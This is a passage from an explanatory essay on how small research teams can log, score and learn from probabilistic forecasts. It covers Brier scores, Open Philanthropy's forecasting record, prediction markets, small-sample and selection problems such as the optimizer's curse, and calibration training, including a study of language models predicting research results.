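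The ballot records opinions, and members may vote for the project because they have just spent months on it. But it gives the team a dated record of whether members think the project was worth choosing, which the other three forecasts don't address. Open Philanthropy's staff forecast similar judgments, such as an 80% chance that they would want to renew a grant, or a 75% chance that an expert they trusted would think a grantee's work very good after two years.

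### Collecting and scoring the forecasts

Members should enter their probabilities privately before they discuss the project. If a senior researcher says "80%" first, others will probably move their numbers towards it, and the team loses much of the benefit of asking several people. Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed advice on forecasting for Open Philanthropy in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts* and noted that several people's combined judgments are often more accurate than any one person's.

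The arithmetic shows why independence matters. For any single question:

Squared error of the average forecast = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

Suppose four members forecast 80%, 70%, 50% and 40%, and the event doesn't happen. Their squared errors average 0.385. The average forecast, 60%, has a squared error of 0.36. The difference of 0.025 is the variance of the four forecasts. Because variance can't be negative, the average forecast never scores worse than the members' average score. But if all four give the leader's 80%, the variance is zero and averaging doesn't improve the score. Averaging also can't remove an error that everyone shares, such as optimism about dates.

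After the discussion, members can enter a second number, but the log should keep the first. They may also revise their forecasts at milestone reviews, but a forecast made a week before the deadline is weak evidence of the judgment that led the team to start.

Each entry should name a scorer who is not one of the forecasters and preferably doesn't work on the project. On the settling date, the scorer sees the claim, the rule and the evidence, but not the probabilities. Hiding the probabilities makes it harder for the scorer to favor a colleague, even unconsciously.

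The team then gives each person their results. Open Philanthropy gives every grant investigator a chart that compares their stated probabilities with how often the events happened. Researchers with a dozen scored forecasts won't learn much from such a chart, so they may learn more from rereading the forecasts they got most wrong. Practice on questions with known answers can give them faster feedback on their calibration.

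### Open Philanthropy's record

By 16 March 2022, Open Philanthropy's staff had made 2,850 forecasts, of which 1,345 were due for scoring. They had marked 743 of these true or false and set aside another 115, for example because the claim was vague, checking it would take too long, or the grant never happened. The remaining 487 were overdue, mostly because staff wait to score forecasts about an active grant until they consider renewing it. So only 55% of the forecasts due had been scored, and they weren't a random sample.

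Most of these forecasts are about what Open Philanthropy's grantees would do, such as hire staff in two more countries by a certain date, rather than about its own staff's research. Someone who funds a project is less personally invested in it than the person doing the work, and knows less about it. Open Philanthropy's record is good evidence that an organisation can keep a log for years, but weak evidence of how accurately researchers would forecast their own results.

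The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.217 and were fairly well calibrated overall. The clearest exception was the group above 90%, where only 5 of 8 events happened. Open Philanthropy's own formula gives a 90% credible interval of about 34% to 83% for the true rate in this group. The staff were probably overconfident in forecasts above 90%, but eight forecasts are too few to show by how much.

There is a more interesting pattern in the middle of the range, where there are many more forecasts:

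| Stated probability | Scored forecasts | Share that came true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |

For forecasts between 50% and 80%, the success rate hardly rose with the stated probability. The three groups in this range contain 44% of all scored forecasts. A manager who chose a grant with a 75% forecast over one with a 55% forecast would have gained very little.

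### Splitting the Brier score into its parts

A single Brier score doesn't show whether a forecaster's probabilities are too extreme or simply uninformative. To find out, put forecasts with similar probabilities into groups and calculate:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error is the squared gap between the average probability in a group of forecasts and the share of that group's events that happened, averaged over all forecasts. Resolution, which measures discrimination, is the squared gap between the share that happened in a group and the overall base rate, averaged the same way. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the base rate, and is highest when half of the events happen. The sum is exact if all forecasts in a group have the same probability and approximate otherwise.

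The earlier example of Ruth, who gave every project the base rate, and Karim, who gave each one either 95% or 5%, makes the difference clear:

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Karim | 0.024 | 0.082 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Open Philanthropy | 0.004 | 0.037 | 0.250 | 0.217 |

*How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (Prieto, 2022), the slides for a talk, gives the sum for Open Philanthropy as 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250 = 0.217. Open Philanthropy's staff were more like Ruth than Karim. Perfect calibration would have improved their score by only 0.004. Their resolution of 0.037 was about 15% of the maximum possible, so almost all the room for improvement lay in distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

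Muehlhauser suspected that people can become well calibrated just by reflecting on the limits of their knowledge, but need to gather information about each question to achieve good resolution. Staff made most of their forecasts in seconds or minutes. A reader of the post suggested another explanation, that staff chose questions they were especially unsure about. About a third of the scored forecasts were between 40% and 60%, which fits both explanations.

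The clinical trial investigators' forecasts of positive results had a worse Brier score than Open Philanthropy's, but their resolution was higher, at roughly 0.06 by the same formula. The comparison is rough, but the investigators mostly needed to lower their probabilities, while the grantmakers needed to learn more about each grant.

Prieto also notes in the slides that the forecasts didn't seem to become more accurate over time. Coefficient Giving says its grantmakers still often make probabilistic predictions, but it doesn't appear to have published newer accuracy figures. The most comparable later record is from GiveWell, which had results for 198 of the 660 forecasts it made between 2021 and 2023. Events it considered unlikely happened slightly more often than forecast, and likely ones slightly less often. GiveWell also found that it and the organisations it funds were often optimistic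 about timelines.

### How logs go wrong

People can improve their Brier score by choosing easy questions. Suppose a researcher forecasts ten real uncertainties at 50%, and five of them happen, for a score of 0.25. The researcher then adds twenty near-certainties at 99%, such as "we will still have access to the computing cluster in June". All of them happen, and the score falls to 0.08. Splitting the score doesn't correct for this, because the easy questions count as resolution. This researcher would have a resolution of 0.056, higher than Open Philanthropy's, even though the forecasts on the ten uncertain questions didn't distinguish the events that happened from those that didn't.

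People can favor easy questions without meaning to. Prieto found that Open Philanthropy's long-range forecasts were about as accurate as its short-range ones, and suggested that staff may avoid long-range questions that look too hard. A team can limit this problem by asking the same four questions about every project, though they will fit some projects badly. It can also have a colleague write the questions. Open Philanthropy was trying this in 2022, but Prieto doubted that it would scale, because the colleague needs a lot of context and the investigators have little time to provide it. In a team of ten, colleagues already have much of this context, and having one of them write the questions takes perhaps an hour per project.

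Generous scoring is a greater risk when forecasters score their own forecasts, as Open Philanthropy's usually did. The investigator who made a forecast was typically also the person in contact with the grantee, so nobody else knew what had happened. Prieto warned that people might settle ambiguous cases in their own favour without realising it. In a research team, someone who forecast a 10-point drop in flattery and measured 9.6 may remember a bug in one run and exclude that run.

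An independent scorer with a written rule can prevent most of this. However, the scorer needs time to understand the experiment, and a strict rule will sometimes give a silly answer. The team should accept that answer and add a comment, because changing the rule afterwards defeats its purpose. The team should also count the forecasts it sets aside as impossible to score. If a project leader asks to set aside three forecasts and all three were on track to be wrong, the remaining record will look too good.

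A project leader may also inflate a forecast to get the project approved. The Brier score discourages this to some extent, because it is a proper scoring rule, which means that people get their best expected score by giving their real probability. If someone believes that an event has probability p but states q, their expected score is:

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Someone who thinks an outcome is 60% likely expects a Brier score of 0.24 if they forecast 60%, and a worse score of 0.33 if they forecast 90%. But a researcher who overstates the odds to get staff and computing time receives them now and the worse score months later. A commenter on Open Philanthropy's post suggested that salesmanship might explain why some forecasts above 90% failed.

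Once a project has approval, its leader may be tempted to understate its chance of success instead. A leader who forecasts 30% will disappoint nobody if the project fails and will look brilliant if it succeeds. For a leader who believes the chance is 60%, saying 30% worsens the expected score exactly as much as saying 90%, but again the leader may care more about appearances than about the score.

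The team can base its decision on forecasts from members with no stake in the project, and keep the leader's forecast sealed until afterwards. The drawback is that the person who knows most about the project has less influence. The team should also keep forecasts out of decisions about pay and promotion. Prieto said he was very afraid of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people aim for it, because the investigators both chose and scored their own predictions.

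Separating forecasts from targets also helps. Google advised its staff to set quarterly objectives that they would meet about 65% of the time. A team can likewise aim to finish by 1 March while forecasting a 40% chance of doing so.

Researchers can often bring about the outcome they forecast. This is fine when someone who forecast an 80% chance of finishing on time works harder to finish. It is harmful when they meet the deadline by dropping a control experiment, or when someone who forecast failure lets the project fail. The rule for settling the forecast can require the control experiment, but this makes the rule longer, and the team can't anticipate every shortcut. The team can also score forecasts by people on the project separately from everyone else's.

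Outside forecasters can also overestimate how likely someone is to do something. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied 6,150 questions on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. Each question asked whether the person who wrote it would do something, such as finish a thesis draft by Friday. Final prices implied an average probability of 49.4%, but only 45.0% of the events happened, a gap of 4.4 points. The gap was 9.4 points for questions with final prices between 20% and 80%. For questions about events outside anyone's own life, the overall gap was only 0.9 points.

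The observers, like the authors, were optimistic, since the optimism also appeared in markets where the author never traded. Buehler and colleagues, by contrast, found that observers overestimated how long other people would take. Chen and colleagues suggest that strangers see a person's goal but know little about their habits. A team can give its outside forecasters its track record, for example by writing "three of our last eight similar projects finished on time" next to the question. Someone has to maintain the list of past projects, which will be short at first.

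### Prediction markets inside companies

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays 1 token and trades at 0.60, traders read the price as a 60% probability, and anyone who thinks the chance is higher can profit by buying. In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) found that markets at Google, Ford and an anonymous company improved on experts' forecasts, reducing the mean squared error by as much as 25%.

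Cowgill and Zitzewitz's 2013 draft identifies the third company as Koch Industries and gives more detail on the results at each company. At Ford, the market's mean squared error in predicting weekly car sales was about a quarter lower than the professional forecasters'. This is the fairest comparison, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.104). At Google the improvement was similar, but the "experts" were product managers whom the organisers had asked to divide the possible outcomes into equally likely ranges. They may have put less effort into this than into a formal forecast. At Koch the improvement was 8 to 9%.

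Aggregation worked less well for deadlines. In the 38 Google markets on whether projects would finish on schedule, the draft's estimates imply that traders overpriced completion by roughly 24 percentage points. Traders showed no statistically significant optimism about demand for Google's products. Project members and their friends tended to bet optimistically on their project. Other experienced employees made money by betting against this optimism, which helped correct prices, and the bias had mostly disappeared by the end of the period. This correction depends on having enough informed people who don't work on the project.

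Anonymity could also help by making employees less afraid to bet on bad news, since nobody can trace their bets. *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) points out that an employee with bad news may keep quiet, which makes the market too optimistic. Fortune's *How employees who bet can guide a company's future* (2010) describes markets run by the startup Crowdcast, in which managers couldn't see who had bet what. At one video game company, people closer to the top made worse predictions. But Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared markets with experts, not anonymous markets with named ones, so their results don't show how much anonymity adds.

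Managers also have to be willing to hear unfavorable forecasts. In Google's internal prediction market, traders bet heavily that the company would again fail to make a senior hire, as it had for six quarters. An executive joked about the unflattering forecast at a company meeting and announced changes to the plan, and the company made the hire that quarter. Cowgill and Zitzewitz also knew of four cases at other companies where senior managers had internal markets shut down or limited after traders forecast problems with projects.

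### Could a team of ten run a market?

A team of ten could technically run a prediction market. Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* describes what was probably the first corporate market, which the economist Robin Hanson built for a software startup in 1990. It had 18 participants. Ford and Koch used software that always offers to trade and adjusts the price after each purchase, so a trader doesn't need to find a colleague to take the other side.

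The price probably wouldn't be very informative, though. Google's markets had 1,465 traders and Ford's had 902. Koch's had only 57, and its prices were well calibrated, but its questions were about things like commodity prices and elections, which the traders couldn't influence. The Manifold markets are a closer match for a small team, since half of them had nine or fewer observers and the person each market was about controlled the outcome. Their prices were too optimistic, and that person made much of the correction, often on the last day, too late to help with planning.

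Ten people in one office also have fewer independent opinions than ten strangers. Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, found strong correlations between the trades of Google employees who sat within a few feet of each other. Trades in a small team's prediction market would also be hard to keep anonymous. If three people work on a project and the price collapses the day after a failed experiment, everyone can guess who sold. The market would also let those three profit from their project's failure.

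The team can get most of the benefit of a prediction market by collecting sealed forecasts through a form and publishing only the average and the range. One person outside the project holds the list that matches forecasts to names, so that each member can receive their own score. Unlike a market, the sealed poll doesn't update continuously or give extra weight to people who are willing to bet more. It also relies on the person with the list to keep it private. However, each round takes only a few minutes, and every member, including those who would never have traded, gives a probability for every question.

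## What a short and selected record can show

After several years of keeping a forecast log, a small research team may have only about twenty scored projects. It chose those twenty because they looked better than the alternatives, and it doesn't know how the alternatives would have turned out. Careful scoring can't correct for the small sample or the selection, so the team needs to know how much it can learn from its record.

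### Too few projects

Suppose a team gives each of 20 projects an 80% chance of success, and 13 succeed. That is a success rate of 65%, so the team looks overconfident. But a perfectly calibrated team will sometimes be this unlucky. If the projects succeed or fail independently, the probability of 13 or fewer successes is:

P(X ≤ 13) = Σ C(20, k) × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.087, summing over k from 0 to 13

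X is the number of successes, k is each value X can take, and C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 20 projects succeed. A calibrated team would do this badly or worse about 9% of the time. With 12 successes the figure would be 3%, so one project makes a large difference.

The US standards agency gives a formula for the number of cases needed in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page of its statistics handbook:

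N ≥ [(z₁ × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / δ]²

N is the number of scored forecasts, p₀ is the success rate the team claims (0.80), p₁ is the true rate (0.65), and δ is the difference between them (0.15). A z₁ of 1.96 gives a calibrated team a 5% chance of wrongly looking miscalibrated in either direction. A z₂ of 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the overconfidence if it is real. The part in square brackets comes to about 7.9, and its square is 62.5, so the team needs 63 forecasts. A correction on the same page raises this to about 70 because the formula is an approximation. With only 20 forecasts, the team would detect the overconfidence about 24% of the time.

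The number depends heavily on the size of the error:

| True success rate behind claims of 80% | Forecasts needed |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 17 |
| 65% | 63 |
| 70% | 137 |
| 75% | 528 |

A short record can therefore reveal gross overconfidence but not moderate overconfidence. Only forecasts near 80% count towards these totals. A team that finishes eight projects a year would need eight years to collect 63, even if it gave every project a probability near 80%. Only eight of Open Philanthropy's 743 scored forecasts were above 90%.

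Political scientists have a similar problem judging forecasts of US presidential elections, which happen only every four years. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, argue that there is too little data to judge the forecasters. Berry (2024), in *It Is Possible to Evaluate Presidential Forecasts in Less than Millennia*, replies that various statistical methods can evaluate them in a reasonable time.

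A research team can adjust its forecasts without waiting for proof. Thirteen successes in 20 are about 3.4 times as likely if the true rate is 65% as if it is 80%. A team that considered the two rates equally likely beforehand should now give the lower one a probability of about 77%. Most researchers in the studies of trials and conference papers were too optimistic, so the team could reasonably lean towards the lower rate from the start. It could sensibly lower its next forecast on this evidence, but it shouldn't conclude that a particular member has poor judgment.

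### Projects that fail together

The calculation above assumed that the projects were independent, but projects in the same research direction tend to fail together if the main assumption they share is wrong.

Suppose the 20 projects belong to four directions with five projects each. In the extreme case, the five projects in a direction succeed or fail together, and each direction has an 80% chance of success. The team then has four independent outcomes rather than 20. A calibrated team would see ten or fewer successes 18% of the time, because that happens whenever at least two directions fail. If all 20 projects were independent, it would see so few only 0.3% of the time. Ten successes could therefore be strong evidence of overconfidence or ordinary bad luck, depending on how closely the projects are linked.

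Most cases lie between these extremes. A standard approximation for the number of independent cases that a record is worth is:

Effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

N is the number of projects, m is the number in each direction, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the outcomes of two projects in the same direction, where ρ is 0 if the outcomes are unrelated and 1 if the projects always succeed or fail together. With 20 projects, five in each direction, and a correlation of 0.5, the record gives as much information as 20 / 3 ≈ 6.7 independent projects. The team would need about 189 projects to match 63 independent ones.

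A team can't estimate ρ well from so few projects, but it can log which assumption each project depends on and forecast that assumption separately. For example, it might give a 90% chance that a certain kind of internal activity reflects what a model believes, and give each project that relies on this an 89% chance of success if the assumption holds. That implies about an 80% chance overall for each project. If the assumption proves false, the team scores one bad forecast and sets aside the conditional forecasts, instead of counting five separate errors.

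### Why the chosen project tends to disappoint

Selection causes a different problem, which would remain even if the team had hundreds of projects. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero for an option of any given true value. This happens because the option with the highest estimate is more likely than the others to have been overestimated.

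The proof is short. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets it out alongside extracts from the original paper. Call the chosen option c and the truly best option b. Write V for an option's estimated value and μ (mu) for its true value. Then:

V(c) − μ(c) ≥ V(b) − μ(b)

The chosen option has at least as high an estimate as the truly best option, b, and at most as high a true value. The disappointment, which is the chosen option's estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the same difference for b. Because the estimate for b is unbiased, that difference averages zero for b, so the disappointment must average zero or more.

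Smith and Winkler calculated the average disappointment when all the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed. It is 0.85 times the standard deviation of the errors (a measure of their spread) with three options, and 1.54 times with ten. The disappointment is smaller when the options differ in quality, because the choice then depends less on luck.

However, the average disappointment doesn't shrink as quickly as Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options whose true values are spaced one standard deviation of the estimation error apart, they originally gave a figure of 0.22. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) raised it to 0.54 after a reader at a consulting firm alerted them to an error in their simulation, an outside check that a closed team doesn't have.

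Even specialists often overlook selection. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined 55 papers on data-driven decisions published in *Management Science* over a decade. All but two relied on a method in which selection is known to inflate the estimated benefits of the chosen policy.

### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the team would have expected before it looked at the project in detail. When the true values and the errors both follow normal distributions, the corrected estimate is:

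Corrected value = M + α × (V − M), where α = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

M is the average true value of comparable projects, V is the team's estimate for this one, τ (tau) is the standard deviation of the true values, and σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the errors. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage because it moves every estimate towards the average. The fraction α (alpha) is the share of the estimate's original distance from the average that the team keeps. If the errors are small, α is close to 1 and the estimate hardly moves.

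Suppose the true values of ten candidate projects average 0, and the true values and estimation errors each have a standard deviation of 1. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41, and the highest of the ten averages 1.54 × 1.41 ≈ 2.2. Since α is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5, the true value of that project averages about 1.1. On average, the team gets half of what it expected, even though it made no systematic error in estimating the ten candidates.

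It was still right to choose that project. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician who had studied the effect independently, explains that the curse inflates the estimate but doesn't make the decision wrong. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) makes the same distinction for companies that test several versions of a product and adopt the most successful. In the ten-project example, the estimate for the chosen project is about 1.1 too high. The truly best project is worth 1.54 on average, about 0.45 more than the chosen one, because the team sometimes picks the wrong project. Shrinkage removes the inflation but not this loss, because it doesn't change the order of projects that are equally uncertain.

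Shrinking estimates toward the average can change how projects rank when some estimates are much less certain than others. Suppose a familiar project has an estimated value of 1.5 with an error standard deviation of 0.5, while an ambitious one has an estimated value of 3 with an error standard deviation of 2. If the true values of both kinds of project average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the familiar project's estimate shrinks to 1.2 and the ambitious one's to 0.6, so the team should prefer the familiar project. But the true values of ambitious projects may vary more. If their standard deviation is 2, the ambitious project's estimate shrinks only to 1.5, and it ranks first again.

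So the correction is only as accurate as the team's assumptions about the average and spread of the true values. Readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a forum post that recommends this method, asked where those assumptions should come from. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) warns that people usually assume too wide a spread, which leaves some of the inflation uncorrected. Companies that run many experiments can estimate the spread from their own data. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) reports good results at Meta from a version of the correction that shrinks each experiment's estimate by a different amount.

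A small team can roughly estimate α by having two members score the same set of proposals privately. If their errors are independent, the correlation between their scores is an estimate of α for one member's scores. When Baig and colleagues asked AI safety researchers to compare proposals, one researcher shared another's preference 53% of the time. Assuming a normal distribution, that corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.09, so a team with that correlation would keep less than a tenth of each score's distance from the average. This estimate may be too low for a team choosing between very different projects, since the researchers compared proposals on the same question. If members share the same mistaken belief, their scores will agree and the estimate of α will be too high.

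The team could also split its members into two groups, using one group's scores to choose a project and the other group's scores to estimate its value. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* shows that the second group's estimate has no selection bias if the two groups' errors are independent. But the choice then draws on fewer people's judgment.

Selection affects probabilities of success as well as estimates of value. A team's forecasts can be right on average across all the candidates it considers and still be too high for the ones it picks. This can happen when forecasts are too extreme, as they usually are if the team hasn't allowed for the noise in its own judgment. It wouldn't happen if the forecasts were calibrated at every level, because 80% of the projects called 80% likely would succeed even if the team had picked them for their high forecasts. Selection could explain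 some of the shortfall in the record of 13 successes out of 20.

### The ideas a team turned down

Two teams can have the same record even if one is much better at choosing ideas. Suppose each team considers 40 ideas and runs ten, of which six succeed. At the first team, only three of the 30 rejected ideas would have worked, so it is very good at picking ideas that work. At the second, 18 of the 30 would have worked, the same success rate as among the ideas it ran, so it did no better than choosing at random.

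Drug companies have this problem on a much larger scale. In *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, Scannell, Bosley and colleagues study how well companies' methods for choosing drug candidates predict which ones will help patients. These methods include the gut feeling of experienced scientists and the deliberations of management committees. They measure a method's accuracy by the correlation between its scores and the candidates' actual usefulness in people. Companies can rarely calculate this correlation, because the candidates they reject never reach human trials. Even with complete data, they would need hundreds of cases to distinguish a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7. Scannell and colleagues estimate that this difference could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars for each drug that enters trials, so the quality of selection can matter a great deal even when nobody can measure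 it.

A research team can run short trials of a few of its rejected ideas. It should draw them at random, because if members pick their favourites, they will learn only about the ideas they almost accepted. Suppose each of the two teams tries five of its 30 rejected ideas, and a short trial reliably shows whether an idea works. The first team would see no successes 57% of the time, and the second only 0.6% of the time. So if all five fail, the team can be fairly sure that its selection is better than choosing at random. Five trials can't show how much better, though, because a team with six good ideas among its rejects would also see no successes 30% of the time.

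The trials take time from projects the team thinks are better. They also favour ideas that give quick results, since a method that needs six months will look like a failure after a week. The team can correct for some of this bias by giving the ideas it accepts the same one-week trial and comparing the two groups. The person running a trial shouldn't know which group the idea came from, although that is difficult in a small team. Kanke avoided most of these problems by having an automated system attempt every proposal, including those the AI models had ranked low. As such systems improve, more teams may be able to do the same for small experiments.

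A team that doesn't publish can still follow other groups' published work with little effort. It could log each rejected idea with a forecast, such as a 20% chance that someone will report a working version within two years. It should also record why it rejected the idea, because another group's success doesn't count against a decision to drop a method as too dangerous.

Evidence about ideas the team turned down is harder to interpret. Nobody else may try the idea, or another group may try it, fail and never report the failure. Success can also depend on how well someone presents the work. In his blog post on the optimizer's curse, the statistician recalls that he and two colleagues published a similar analysis in 2007, a year after Smith and Winkler, and that other papers have cited it three times since. He thinks Smith and Winkler made a much better case for the problem's importance. A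 team that had turned down the idea and judged that decision by the 2007 paper's reception would have wrongly concluded that the decision was right.

### Getting more out of a small record

A team with few project outcomes can pool its members' forecasts, but this adds less information than it seems to. If ten people forecast the same 20 projects, the log has 200 forecasts but still only 20 outcomes. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) notes that pooling is often necessary for stable estimates, but that calibration is essentially a property of one person. Pooling can hide differences between members. If one member's 80% forecasts come true 60% of the time, and another's 60% forecasts come true 80% of the time, the pair can look well calibrated on average.

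Lichtenstein and colleagues also warn about studies that ask many people the same few questions. One of their example questions, whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, can make a whole group look overconfident because it misleads nearly everyone. A research team will have the same trouble with a project that the whole field expected to work. Pooling members' forecasts is more informative when they forecast different projects.

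If a team scores its rankings of projects instead of its probabilities, optimism that applies equally to all projects doesn't affect the result. Authors at machine learning conferences also ranked their own papers better than they forecast acceptance. But testing rankings also takes many cases. With 13 successes and seven failures, a team that ranked its projects at random would, 95% of the time, get an AUC (the chance that a randomly chosen success was ranked above a randomly chosen failure) between about 0.23 and 0.77. Clinical trial investigators achieved an AUC of 0.76 for positive results, which a record this short could not distinguish from chance. A ranking also doesn't show whether the best project is worth doing.

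The team can also shrink its probabilities towards the base rate, using the same kind of formula as for values. With a base rate of 45% and an α of 0.5, a forecast of 80% becomes 62.5%. This should reduce overconfidence, but the result will be too low for the occasional project that really does have an 80% chance. The team's own base rate is also uncertain, because 13 successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 43% to 82%. A larger set of similar projects from elsewhere may be a better guide, if one exists.

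Forecasting single experiments produces the most data. A researcher who runs two experiments a week could collect 63 outcomes in about seven months, and would learn whether experimental results they forecast at 80% happen about 80% of the time. Outcomes within one project are often correlated, so the record should cover several projects.

However, forecasting experiments may be a different skill from choosing research directions. The clinical trial investigators, for instance, were much better at predicting their trials' results than their timing, and predicting results has even less in common with choosing directions. A researcher might accurately predict how often a lie detector will catch a model's lies in a test set, but be wrong that detectors of this kind will work on more capable models. More forecasts about the test set would not reveal that mistake.

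The team can still log forecasts about its research directions, but it will have very few to score. It might give five directions an 80% chance each over a decade and see three succeed. Even a calibrated team would get three or fewer successes 26% of the time. When reviewing its choice of directions, the team may learn more from the reasons it wrote down at the start than from the score.

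## Practising on questions whose answers are already known

A team that keeps its own results private can still practise forecasting on published research, which offers thousands of questions with known answers. Members can make and score forecasts in an afternoon instead of waiting years for enough of their own projects to finish. This saves time, but it's much less certain to improve their judgment about their own work.

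### Exercises on finished research

The simplest exercise is to read a paper's introduction and methods, cover the rest, and predict the results. One member picks papers that the others haven't read and writes the questions. Researchers mostly publish successes, so someone who always answers yes to "did the method work?" will score well. It's better to ask how large the effect was, or which of two variants did better.

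Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked researchers to predict which of two published methods had worked better, and each prediction took about nine minutes. At that rate, the 63 forecasts needed to detect moderate overconfidence would take one person under ten hours.

Predicting a mentor's advice gives similarly quick feedback. If the advice is surprising, the researcher can restate the mentor's reasoning until the mentor agrees with the summary, because the reasoning will apply to more cases than the advice. For larger choices, the researcher can list ten project ideas, score each from 1 to 10, have the mentor score the same list separately, and discuss the biggest gaps. A closed team can also have new members read old project proposals from its archive and forecast each outcome before hearing how the projects ended.

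Another exercise tests planning. The player studies a level of the puzzle game Baba Is You and writes a complete solution, with a probability for each step, before making a move. Three junior alignment researchers tried this in separate sessions. Three times each, they decided that the level looked impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, and gave that assumption about a 70% chance. All nine assumptions were wrong. A later group that included more experienced people did somewhat better, and one of them solved the level at the first attempt.

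Puzzle designers try to mislead players, so researchers probably do better than this on real projects, but they can easily make the same mistake. A team that sees only one route to success for its agenda may start to treat the assumption behind that route as likely, because otherwise it would have no plan. Members can guard against this by forecasting how likely the assumption is to be true before they discuss what depends on it.

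### Whether the skill carries over

A randomised study has tested almost the same exercise on cancer specialists. In *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results*, Doussau, Kane and colleagues (2023) asked some of 148 experts to predict the outcomes of five recently finished trials and told them how accurate they had been. All the experts then forecast the results of trials that were still running. The trained group's Brier score was 0.21 and the untrained group's was 0.22, a difference that chance could easily explain.

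Five trials is very little practice, and neither group had much overconfidence to correct. Both had a calibration index of 0.01, compared with 0.064 for the investigators who forecast positive results for their own trials in Benjamin and colleagues' study. The two studies covered different trials, but the gap suggests that researchers may be well calibrated about other people's projects and still too optimistic about their own. Practising on other people's research would not reveal that optimism.

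General-knowledge questions are even further from a team's work. In *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*, Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019) asked 54 current and recent petroleum engineering students for ranges that they were 80% sure contained the right answer. Before training, the trained group's ranges contained it 42% of the time. After the group received feedback on its overconfidence, this rose to about 59% on new general-knowledge questions, but it was only about 50% on petroleum engineering questions, no better than the untrained group.

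The comparison may understate transfer, because 72% of the untrained group had learned about calibration before the experiment, compared with 40% of the trained group. Babadimas and colleagues conclude that any transfer was far from complete, and suggest that the students didn't recognise that the same skill applied to their own subject.

Training can also teach people to lower their confidence on all kinds of questions, even those where it is already too low. Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a commercial course lasting three to four hours. The analysts' ranges had been too narrow and improved after the course. On true-or-false questions, the analysts had been underconfident and became more so. The study had no untrained group for comparison, and both tests asked about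 the populations of cities, so the results don't show how the course affected the analysts' forecasts at work.

The person who ran the puzzle sessions had a similar experience. He became good at a calibration game within a couple of hours, but the skill transferred poorly to forecasting things he cared about. Longer training may transfer better. In a laboratory experiment, eight sessions of feedback on confidence in a visual task also improved people's confidence judgments in a memory task.

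A research team should therefore practise on questions close to its own work, but it shouldn't assume that a good score on practice questions applies to its own projects. It can check by comparing members' practice forecasts with their forecasts about the team's projects. If a member's 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time for published papers but 55% of the time for the team's projects, the member needs to correct only the forecasts about the team's projects.

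### Researchers and language models on the same questions

Wen and colleagues built their test from conference papers. Each question pairs two methods from the same paper, such as two ways of getting a language model to ignore its safety training, and the answer is the one that did better on most of at least three benchmarks. They collected 6,000 pairs for training a model and 1,585 for testing it.

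Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics, to judge 45 of the test pairs. The majority answer among the five was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), no better than guessing. Counting only the most accurate person on each topic raised this to just 60%, which overstates the researchers' skill because the same answers were used to select those people and to score them. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that the team had trained on the 6,000 pairs, and that could look up older papers, was right on 29 (64.4%). Someone guessing would get 29 or more right about 4% of the time, so the model probably had some skill, but the size of its lead over the researchers is uncertain.

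On the full test set, the trained model was right 77% of the time, and GPT-4.1 without the training about 52%. Other leading models of the time also did little or no better than chance, partly because their answers were inconsistent. Wen and colleagues asked each question twice, with the methods in opposite orders, and counted a model as wrong if its answer changed, so a model that guessed afresh each time would score 25%.

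A model could also score well because its training data included the results. To prevent this, Wen and colleagues included in every test pair at least one method from a paper published after GPT-4.1's training data ended, let the model look up only papers from before that date, and left the results out of the method descriptions. They also tested whether the model used shortcuts. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing methods did not noticeably mislead it, and it was about as accurate when the older method had won as when the newer one had. However, it relied somewhat on superficial features. Another model suggested 289 of these, such as being more specialised. Across them, accuracy averaged 81% when the winning method had more of the feature and 69% when it had less.

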